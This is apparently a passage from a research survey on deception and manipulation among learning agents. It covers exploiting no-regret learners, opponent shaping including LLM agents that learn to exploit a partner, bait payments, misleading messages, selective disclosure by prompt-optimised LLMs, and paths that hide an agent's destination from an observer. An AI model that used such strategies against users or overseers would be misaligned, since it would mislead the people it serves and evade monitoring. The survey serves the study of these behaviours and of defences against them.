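They also tested three countermeasures: randomly flipping the sign of the victim's nudge after the leak, drawing a fresh nudge, and making the deceiver's signal arrive one round late. Each brought play back close to the honest equilibrium. Flipping and redrawing work only if the leak happens before the victim settles on its action. If the deceiver could observe the action itself in time to respond, only the delay would help.

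### Influence without a false belief

The second producer can also steer the first openly. If it commits to making 1 unit whatever happens, the first producer's best reply is to make 0.5.

| | First producer makes | First producer earns | Second producer makes | Second producer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Open commitment | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
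| Deception (cΓ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.281 |

Open commitment costs the first producer more than deception does, but it involves no false belief. By one test, steering is deceptive if the learner would behave differently if it knew the opponent's whole plan, including how the plan will change over time, and the opponent gains from the learner's ignorance. If the learner would behave the same way, the opponent is only influencing it.

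The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible. In this market it is 0.25. It is a useful benchmark for steering because a player can reach it without misleading anyone.

### Exploiting a running tally

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much a player, the optimiser, can earn against a no-regret learner in a repeated game. The learner's shortfall against the best single action in hindsight is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If none of the learner's actions is redundant (never better than some mixture of the others), the optimiser can earn arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round. It repeats its commitment strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the best one. A learner that kept replying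 differently would build up regret, so it must give the desired reply in nearly every round, which counts as influence by the test above.

Deng and colleagues use a small game to prove that the optimiser can do better against mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total reward so far. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with higher totals.

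| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

*Payoffs to the optimiser (rows), then to the learner (columns). The 0.1 replaces a quantity that shrinks towards zero in the proof.*

The optimiser benefits when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimiser announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would switch to Mid. If it announced exactly half, Right would still be a best reply, but the optimiser would average 0, its Stackelberg value.

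Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first 500 rounds, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. Left then loses a point per round, so Right takes the lead after about 50 more rounds. Mid gains a point per round but takes all 500 remaining rounds to reach zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns about 900 points.

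The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) uses this game to argue that an exploitable learner can have no regret. The learner also does no worse than it would have against the announced strategy. But if it had known about the switch, it would have played Mid in the second half and earned about 500 points. The optimiser's gain depends on the learner acting as though the past would continue, so the plan is deceptive even though regret, the usual measure of harm, is zero.

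A no-swap-regret learner follows a stricter rule. For each action, it checks whether another action would have done better in the rounds where it played that action. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that such a learner would not be exploited by this kind of switch. Once it has played Right for a while against Bottom, it would find that Mid would have done better in those rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that no optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round against a no-swap-regret learner. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game.

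In zero-sum games, this still leaves some room for exploitation. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an optimiser that knows the exact update rule can force regret of at least the order of the larger of C₁/η and C₂ηT over T rounds. With the usual step size η, proportional to 1/√T, that loss grows like √T, so the loss per round becomes negligible as T grows. The counting learner that lost a point every two rounds in the game by Ahmadi and colleagues lacked this protection because it followed its tally rigidly.

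The guarantees also depend on the learner's budget and the number of learners. A learner with a limited budget, such as a bidder in repeated auctions, must decide whether to spend now or save. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that such a learner cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence of opposing moves, though it can against a stationary opponent. More learners can make the optimiser's task harder. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser gets less than the Stackelberg value, because the learners' joint behaviour need not settle into a Nash equilibrium.

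The optimiser may also have to find its strategy by trial and error. In one family of games in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds it needs to discover the Stackelberg strategy grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but at least exponentially against mean-based learners. So although no-swap-regret learners are harder to exploit, they can be easier to lead without deception.

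### Controlling a Q-learner

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) treats the learners' tables of values as a system that an opponent can control. The Q-learners play a repeated matrix game and keep one value per action, which they update only after taking that action. A strategic opponent that knows the payoffs, the update rule and the starting values, and sees every move, can reproduce the tables exactly. It then faces an ordinary planning problem whose state is the learners' tables. The researchers divided the range of each value into intervals and solved the resulting problem by dynamic programming.

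In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time, although defecting yields a higher reward in any single round. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% and that player's discounted utility rose from 0.104 to 0.205. The strategic player got the learner to cooperate while it defected. The learner keeps cooperating as long as its estimated value for cooperating is higher than for defecting, so the strategic player can defect often if it cooperates enough to keep it higher.

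The same technique can help the learners. In a three-player game with aligned interests, replacing one Q-learner with a strategic player raised everyone's average payoff from 0.159 to 0.240. But when the strategic player's interests opposed those of the two learners, the learners' payoff fell from 0.147 to 0.081. The strategic player had complete knowledge, and Arslantas and colleagues intend it as a benchmark for less capable opponents.

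### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, an agent learns to influence how others learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. A naive learner with policy parameters θ¹ improves its expected return V¹(θ¹, θ²) as though the other agent's parameters θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent instead improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V² is the step it expects the other agent to take next. This adds a term to its own update, proportional to

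(∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The first factor describes which changes in the other agent's policy would benefit the LOLA agent. The second describes how the LOLA agent's policy alters the other agent's next step. Unlike the victim in the deceptive bandit, whose slope estimate was wrong, a naive learner facing LOLA can have an accurate slope for the current policies. Its only mistake is to assume that the LOLA agent's policy will stay fixed.

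In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA agents cooperated by learning tit-for-tat, where each copies the other's last move. Tit-for-tat works just as well on an opponent that knows about it, so it influences the opponent without deceiving it.

Two agents that try to shape each other can also both do badly. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes failures of LOLA to both agents pushing ahead because each expects the other to yield. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in the game of chicken, where two drivers who both go straight lose 100 points each.

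Lu and colleagues built a shaper, M-FOS, that looks further ahead than LOLA's single step. It treats a whole episode as one move in a longer game. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own next policy, aiming for the highest total reward over 100 episodes. M-FOS learns by trial and error and does not need to know the opponent's learning rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

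| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

*Average scores from Lu and colleagues.*

A player who always defects can never average less than −2, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting throughout. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between outright defection and an extortionate policy, so the learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped. Under the extortionate policy, cooperating more raises the learner's payoff a little and M-FOS's a lot.

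Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and works out its best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 by extortion. This opponent had no false belief about the policy it faced, so the result shows coercion. The naive learner's score below −2, by contrast, depended on the learner being out of date. Influence can also leave the learner better off than when it started. In simulations from *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), a reinforcement learner playing against a fixed selfish strategy steadily raised its own payoff, but raised the other player's even more.

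M-FOS's win over LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each pairing. Against LOLA, one method produced the exploitation shown in the table, while the other led to near-mutual cooperation, with each agent scoring about −1.

In the matrix games, M-FOS could read the opponent's policy directly. In the Coin Game, a 3×3 gridworld with red and blue coins, it had only past play to work from. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two ordinary policy gradient learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Against M-FOS, such a learner scored −24.62 while M-FOS scored 44.26, and the learner learned to pick up more coins of its own colour, leaving M-FOS's coins alone. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each.

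Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, extended the idea to language models. They trained two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its choices. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the learner's later behaviour.

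In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and scored 1 point each per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper first reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game that two ordinary learners played to a draw, the shaper won almost every round. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce these effects.

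Shaping helped both sides when both could gain. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by jointly pursuing a stag but often settle for hares, the average score of both models rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model, two-action games and single-word moves, so the experiment does not show how shaping works through conversation. It also applies only to models that keep training on their encounters. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method that can handle more than two agents, continuous actions and partial observability, and applies shaping to a socially useful goal.

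### Paying others to learn badly

When agents can reward one another, each learner maximises its reward from the environment plus any rewards from the other agents. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, argues that this gives a deceiver an unusually direct way to influence another agent's learning. A learner that accepts every reward from other agents can be lured into a policy that is bad for it.

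Chelărescu's main example is Harvest, a game in which agents gather apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent with an unlimited supply of rewards could use them to get the others to stop exploring. It could then keep most of the apples for itself and even strip the orchard.

This scenario is based on argument, since Chelărescu ran no experiments for the review, and the studies it cites mostly found that payments and similar incentives improve cooperation. Lupu and Precup found that gifts helped agents in Harvest avoid exhausting the orchard. Several of the cited studies warn that agents might misuse such incentives, but Chelărescu describes deception through incentives as largely unexplored. In the review's most dramatic result, a StarCraft II team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, but this followed an attack on one agent's observations and provides little evidence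 about payments.

Whether a payment deceives a learner depends on whether it continues. If staying out of the orchard earns the learner 2 points per round in gifts and picking apples would earn it 1, the learner is better off accepting, and the payer has bought its cooperation. The payment becomes bait if the payer stops once the habit has formed. Suppose a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 considers only immediate reward and has learned values of 2 for staying out and 1 for picking. When the gifts stop, its value for staying out shrinks by a tenth each round it stays out, so apart from any exploratory moves, it stays away for seven unpaid rounds before that value falls below 1 and it returns to picking.

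The limits on the deceiver's gifts matter just as much. If its supply is unlimited, gifts don't reduce its own reward and it can keep giving them forever. In Lupu and Precup's experiments, the most successful arrangement deducted each gift from the giver's own reward. Under that rule, the deceiver in the example loses 2 points in every round in which it gives a gift, and must recover them from the apples it gains. Deducting gifts therefore reduces the deceiver's gain from luring, but luring can still be worthwhile when the prize is large.

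Chelărescu suggests letting agents reject payments from givers with a poor reputation, and considers having them punish those who gain an unfair advantage. Punishment requires agents to work out whether another agent's success came from deception, which is hard for a learner that has itself been deceived.

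## False messages between learning agents

A deceiver that lures a learner with gifts may have to give up some of its own reward to provide them. Cheap talk, such as discussion in hidden-role games or unenforceable promises in negotiation, takes nothing from the speaker's reward, and no outside party such as a court can verify it. Lying reduces that reward no more than telling the truth does, so the listener has to consider what the speaker stands to gain.

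### How much a biased sender reveals

The standard model comes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender observes a random number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action y. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)², which is highest when y equals x. The sender's payoff is −(y − x − b)², which is highest when y equals x + b, where b is the sender's bias. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this bias in reinforcement learning terms as the misalignment between two reward functions.

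If the receiver believed every message, the sender would report x + b. A receiver that expected this would subtract b, and the sender would then exaggerate more. The receiver therefore can't rely on precise reports, but it can rely on some vague ones. Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender reveals only whether x is below or above 0.3. The receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the receiver to hear "low" for any lower x and "high" for any higher x, so it has no reason to lie.

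In general, the cutoff between two such messages is at ½ − 2b, where b is the bias. The cutoff reaches zero when b is 0.25, and no information gets through at that bias or above. An equilibrium can support at most two messages when the bias is 0.1, and at most five when it is 0.02. Less information gets through as the two sides' interests diverge, which is Crawford and Sobel's central result.

Every such game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither agent has a reason to change its behavior alone, since the receiver can't learn anything from the messages and the sender can't influence a receiver that ignores them. This holds even if their interests are identical.

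In all these equilibria, the receiver knows what each message means. A conflict of interest makes the messages vaguer, but the sender can exploit the receiver's trust only while the receiver is wrong about how the sender uses messages.

### What learners do with the channel

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple reinforcement learners play a version of this game with six states, six messages and eleven actions. They ran it 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. Most runs ended in a Nash equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version.

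The receiver usually did at least as well as it would have by ignoring the sender. But when Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less, and the sender more, than if the receiver had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but suspect the result has to do with the receiver having several equally good actions to choose from.

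*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a Q-learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it. The receiver represents people who learn the habits of an advice system faster than the system updates. When interests were aligned, the sender always escaped babbling, in which messages carry no information. If the sender used one message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message moved towards that state. This raised the sender's payoff there and reinforced the message. In simulations with 21 states, every run achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

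With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender never settled on a fixed set of messages. It used the same message for all the highest states, and for lower states it kept learning to send the message of a slightly higher state. The message for the lowest state fell out of use and lost its meaning. The sender then began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued. The sender constantly tried to exaggerate, but the receiver kept adapting, and both earned more than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

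Condorelli and Furlan's learners did settle down with similar biases, but their exploration faded to zero. This sender never stops experimenting, which keeps disturbing what its messages mean. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling.

Neural network agents have often failed to communicate when their interests conflict. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that self-interested agents could negotiate fairly through messages with a built-in meaning, but could not effectively use cheap talk, which had no built-in meaning. Prosocial agents, which also value the other side's reward, learned to use it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that self-interested senders give receivers a reason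 to ignore them. But in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), agents trained with standard algorithms learned to communicate even though their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more.

Learning agents can send messages without influencing the agents that receive them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed what they would do next but had no effect on the other agents. A study that only checks whether messages are true could therefore count lies that influenced no other agent.

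### How a learner loses trust

Suppose that in each round one of two equally likely states holds, and the receiver earns 1 for identifying it correctly and 0 otherwise. A sender who knows the state sends a message naming one of the two. After long experience with an honest sender, the receiver values following the message at 1, while guessing without it is worth 0.5. The receiver's learning rate (the step size in Q-learning) is 0.1.

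A new sender now lies every time. Each unrewarded round reduces the receiver's learned value for following the message by a tenth, so after n lies it is 0.9ⁿ. The value is 0.53 after six lies and 0.48 after seven, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the receiver starts guessing. By then it has earned nothing in seven rounds, whereas guessing would have earned it 3.5 on average. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would have switched after two lies, but two honest mistakes in a row would also have made it switch.

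Once the receiver stops following messages, it stops learning about them, so the value it assigns to following them stays at 0.48 even if an honest sender takes over. If the receiver happens to follow another message and that message is true, the value rises to 0.53 and the receiver immediately goes back to following messages.

A constant liar gives away as much information as an honest sender. If the receiver also keeps a value for doing the opposite of what the message suggests, it will learn that this earns 1 every round. If the sender instead tells the truth with probability p, following the message earns p on average and doing the opposite earns 1 − p. The messages are worthless only when p is 0.5, because both options are then no better than guessing. A sender that wants the receiver to fail therefore can't do better in the long run than sending random messages.

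A mostly honest sender can keep deceiving the receiver for much longer. If it lies in one round out of ten, the value of following its messages stays near 0.9, so the receiver keeps following them and nearly every lie succeeds. This suits a sender that cares about only a few of the rounds. The receiver still earns far more than it would by guessing, so its average return gives little sign of the deception.

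### Robots that evolved misleading signals

Deceptive signals can also arise through selection, without any agent learning during its lifetime. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations. The robots searched a three-metre-square arena containing food and poison. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when very close. It gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food and lost points at the same rate at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, visible to the others, without penalty. At most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

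Genes set the connections in each robot's small neural network, which started out random. The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or members of the best colonies. They ran 20 independent lines for each of the four combinations and compared the results with those from colonies with disabled blue lights.

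Blue light improved foraging in three of the four combinations. With identical robots and colony-level selection, 12 lines evolved to signal near the food and 8 near the poison. The lines that signalled near the food had an average score of 260, compared with 197 for the others.

The exception was unrelated robots that competed as individuals. They evolved to emit light far from the food, but in 17 of the 20 lines robots were still attracted to light. These colonies foraged significantly worse than those with disabled lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction began when robots still emitted light at random. Robots gathered at the food, so more light came from there, and following the light led others to food. Robots could then exploit this response by emitting light elsewhere, which reduced crowding at the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

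Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested part of this explanation. When they forced robots to emit light at random, the light became a useful clue to where the food was, and the robots evolved to approach it. When they let light emission evolve too, the information it carried peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply as robots evolved to stay dark near food.

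The information never disappeared completely. As light became less reliable, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer rivals and lost less food to them. This weakened selection against such signals. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues describe this as suppressing information, which is closer to hiding the food than to advertising a false location. The robots remained slightly attracted to light until the end.

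### A self-interested agent inside a team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) studied agents that exchange lists of numbers encoding what they observe. They trained a cooperative team in a gridworld, then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. They trained this agent while keeping the others' policies fixed. Its training accounted for how its messages changed the others' actions and how those actions affected its own reward.

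In the coverage task, six agents earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited. In split coverage, only cells on one side of the map earned rewards. In path planning, each of 16 agents had to reach its own destination without sharing a cell with another agent.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team with a silent selfish agent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
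| Team with a communicating selfish agent | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, communicating | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish agent after the team's retraining | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

*Average return per agent, from Blumenkamp and Prorok.*

The ability to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct the cooperative agents' observations from their messages, then applied it to the selfish agent's messages. The reconstructions misrepresented which cells the selfish agent had covered. Because the decoder had learned only from cooperative agents, these errors could in principle mean that the selfish agent encoded its observations differently. But the cooperative agents' own estimates of the covered area also became wrong,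 which suggests that the messages misled them.

The agent misled the others to get more of a limited supply of reward, although nobody had rewarded it directly for lying. When the researchers put the selfish agent in a separate area, where it had nothing to compete for, communication made no difference to its performance.

The team kept trusting the false messages because its policies were fixed. Once the cooperative agents resumed training, they recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up earning less than it had when it could not communicate. In split coverage and path planning, the retrained team also scored higher than a team trained without communication (50.8 against 38.9, and 27.1 against 22.4), so it had probably learned to discount the selfish agent's messages while still using the honest ones. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together for future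 work, so the experiment does not show whether the selfish agent could have learned new lies.

### Defences and their costs

Retraining can help only after the damage has begun, and only if the rewards reflect it. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) cites research on defences that agents can have beforehand, including certified policies and training against artificial adversaries.

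A certified defence comes with a proof that a small enough number of false messages cannot change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent receives messages from five teammates, one of whom may be lying. For each of the ten possible pairs of messages, it can work out what it would do given only those two, then choose the most common action. The liar's message appears in four pairs, so if the other six all lead to the same action, the agent chooses that action. With groups of three messages, the liar's message would appear in six of the ten groups and the guarantee would fail.

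This protection has a drawback even when every agent is honest, because each vote uses only two of the five messages. It also works only if the honest pairs agree, which requires teammates to have overlapping knowledge. In the coverage task, an agent may be the only one that has seen an area, so there is no honest majority to correct a false report about it.

An agent can learn how much weight to give each message, for instance by comparing it with what the agent can see. It can then use messages that seem reliable, but these may still be false, because a deceiver could tell the truth about everything the receiver can check and lie about the rest. The results of training against artificial liars also depend on which lies the agents meet. If too many practice messages are false, the agents may learn to ignore the channel, and the team loses the benefit of communicating.

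### Persuasion and selective truth

In cheap talk, the sender can change how it uses its messages at any time. In Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal in each state, and the receiver knows the rule. This commitment can benefit the sender.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* uses the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters. A third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. A company gains 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 for every student hired.

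Suppose 100 of 300 students are strong. If the professor recommends only the strong ones, the company hires 100. If the professor recommends everyone, the letters carry no information and the company hires nobody, because each hire would lose it a third of a point on average. But if the professor commits to recommending all 100 strong students and 100 of the weak ones, the company breaks even by hiring those recommended, so it is willing to hire all 200. If the professor recommended slightly fewer weak students, the company would strictly prefer to hire.

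The company follows the recommendations only if they satisfy the obedience constraint. If the professor recommends each weak student with probability q, this constraint is ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × q ≥ 0, so q can be at most ½. The professor gets all the gain from the letters, and the company does no better than if it hired nobody.

The professor influences the company without deceiving it, because the company knows the rule and correctly believes that a recommended student has an even chance of being strong. It becomes deception if the professor uses this rule to build the company's trust and then recommends more weak students without telling it. In long interactions without a formal commitment, the two sides can learn each other's strategies, which has a similar effect. If the company learned slowly, the professor would have an opportunity to cheat.

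*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* extends the theory from fixed signals to written language. Large language models play the professor and the company, and the system optimises their prompts while their parameters stay fixed. Each side starts with one prompt. The system estimates the payoffs for every pairing, calculates an equilibrium mixture of the available prompts, and uses a language model to search for a better prompt for each side. It repeats these steps until the search finds no new prompt for either side. To represent commitment, the company's prompt includes the parts of the professor's prompt that determine how the letters are written.

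The method reproduced the classic results and found strategies that withheld or obscured information. However, the sender models had been trained to behave well and struggled to hide relevant facts, so the researchers had another model grade how much each message concealed, and the sender then revised it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how readily such models would start concealing information on their own.

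In the paper's courtroom example, a prosecutor chooses which existing evidence to show a judge, who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. Suppose there are ten pieces of evidence, of which seven point to guilt if the defendant is guilty and three if the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor always shows three that point to guilt. A judge who mistakes them for a random sample would consider them 35 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, since there are 35 ways to pick three items from seven but only one way to pick three from three. The judge's estimate would rise to 94%. A judge who knew how the prosecutor chose would realise that the prosecutor could show three such pieces whether or not the defendant was guilty, and would stay at 30%.

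Every item the prosecutor showed was true, so checking messages against the facts would not have helped. A learner could discover from experience how little such evidence means, but only if it later finds out which defendants were guilty.

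## Agents that hide their destination in gridworlds

An agent can mislead an observer through its route alone. In deceptive path planning, an agent walks to one of several candidate goals while an observer tries to guess which. The agent tries to reach its real goal without a long detour and to keep the observer guessing wrongly for as long as possible. These aims conflict because a step towards the real goal usually gives the observer evidence of which goal is real.

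### How long a route can deceive

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), gave the task its standard form. Their example is a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations, while an enemy waits to send an assassin to the right one. The observer assumes that travellers take efficient routes. For each candidate goal, it calculates

d(current position, goal) − d(start, goal),

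where d is the length of the shortest route. The lower the result, the more probable the goal. A step is truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive step on a path is called its last deceptive point.

Most maps limit how close to the real goal this point can be. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. On the shortest route between the goals, they are equally probable at the distance x from the real goal where x − a = (c − x) − b. This gives

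x = (a + c − b) / 2.

Whenever the agent is closer than x to the real goal, that goal looks more probable than the decoy. With several decoys, the limit is the smallest x.

Suppose the agent can move only along rows and columns. Both goals are 4 rows above the start, one 6 columns to the left and the other 6 columns to the right. Each goal is 10 steps from the start and they are 12 steps apart, so x is 6. The agent can walk straight up for 4 steps and then turn towards its goal. This is still a shortest path, and the observer cannot tell which goal the agent is heading for until it turns. If the agent visited the decoy first, it would take 22 steps and still stop deceiving this observer 6 steps from the real goal. If the real goal were on the way to the decoy, x would be 0 and the agent could hide its destination until it stopped there.

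Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems, using video game maps with three decoys each. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Going through a decoy raised this to 375.2, and a human observer would probably notice an agent that walked through a decoy without stopping. The shortest route that stayed deceptive up to the limit averaged only 248.7, or 15% more than the shortest path. The model assumes an observer that does not expect deception, and they anticipated that an observer who saw the same agent repeatedly might adapt.

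### Turning Q-values into beliefs

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, replaced distances with Q-values, which extends the idea to tasks other than walking. Their observer knows a set of candidate reward functions, one for each goal, but not which one the agent is following. For each goal i, it adds up how far the agent's actions have fallen short of the best ones:

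Δᵢ = Σ [ Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′) ]

The sum runs over the states s and actions a on the path so far. A bracket is zero if the action was the best one for goal i, and negative otherwise. The observer then turns these shortfalls into probabilities:

P(i | path) = P(i) exp(Δᵢ) / Σⱼ P(j) exp(Δⱼ)

Here P(i) is the probability that the observer gave goal i before the agent moved.

Suppose a real goal and a decoy have equal priors, and the path so far is optimal for the decoy but 2 units short of optimal for the real goal. The decoy gets a weight of 1 and the real goal gets a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the probability of the real goal is 0.135/1.135, or about 12%. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, a single step directly away from the real goal is enough to create the 2-unit shortfall, because the agent has wasted one step and needs another to undo it.

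If the agent now steps back, its path is also 2 units short of optimal for the decoy, and the probabilities return to 50% each. With fixed step penalties and no discounting, each goal's shortfall is the distance walked so far, plus the distance left to that goal, minus the original distance to it. The distance walked is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the formula and only the agent's current position matters, as in Masters and Sardina's model. The observer infers nothing from the detour, though a suspicious person might.

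Liu and colleagues built two deceptive agents. The ambiguity agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two goals are equally probable and about 0.53 bits when the split is 12% to 88%. This agent therefore hides the truth instead of creating a strong false impression. It also drops decoys that have become implausible, since trying to keep every decoy plausible makes it zigzag. The irrationality agent balances progress against a bonus for behaviour that makes little sense for any of the goals.

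Both agents made the real goal harder to identify than an honest agent did, both in path planning and in a Pacman game. The more erratic of two irrationality agents was the most deceptive, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

The researchers also showed paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a path, people did little better than chance. They were less accurate than the algorithm even when the agent was honest. Early on, they often thought it was more likely to be heading for a different goal, presumably because they expected a trick. The deceptive agents misled people more when there were five goals than when there were three. However, participants earned a flat $4, so they had little incentive to guess well.

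### Learning to deceive by trial and error

For path planning, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values from the known rules of the grid. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* tested what happens when the agent has to learn them from experience. The ambiguity agent did badly because its Q-values were poor along the deceptive route. It trained a separate learner for each goal, and each learner mostly explored the direct routes to its own goal. The deceptive route ran between these direct routes, through cells that the learners had rarely visited.

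The proposed remedy, DEAM, trains the learners together on deceptive routes. At each step, every learner proposes an action. DEAM discards actions that make too little progress towards the real goal and picks among the rest, favouring those that would leave the observer more uncertain. All the learners then learn from the result. The choice is fairly random at first, which gives the learners time to correct their early estimates, and becomes less random as training continues.

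The researchers used 40 grid settings, with eight arrangements of start and goals on each of five maps. The maps were 49×49 or 100×100 cells and ranged from open ground to a maze. DEAM trained for 2.4 million steps with three goals and 3 million with five, and its path costs settled after about 70% of training. It also worked in 32 settings where the agent could move in any direction and choose from a continuous range of speeds.

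| Agent | Average probability of real goal | Path cost | Steps after last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity, calculated Q-values | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity, learned Q-values | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

*Averages over the 40 grid settings.*

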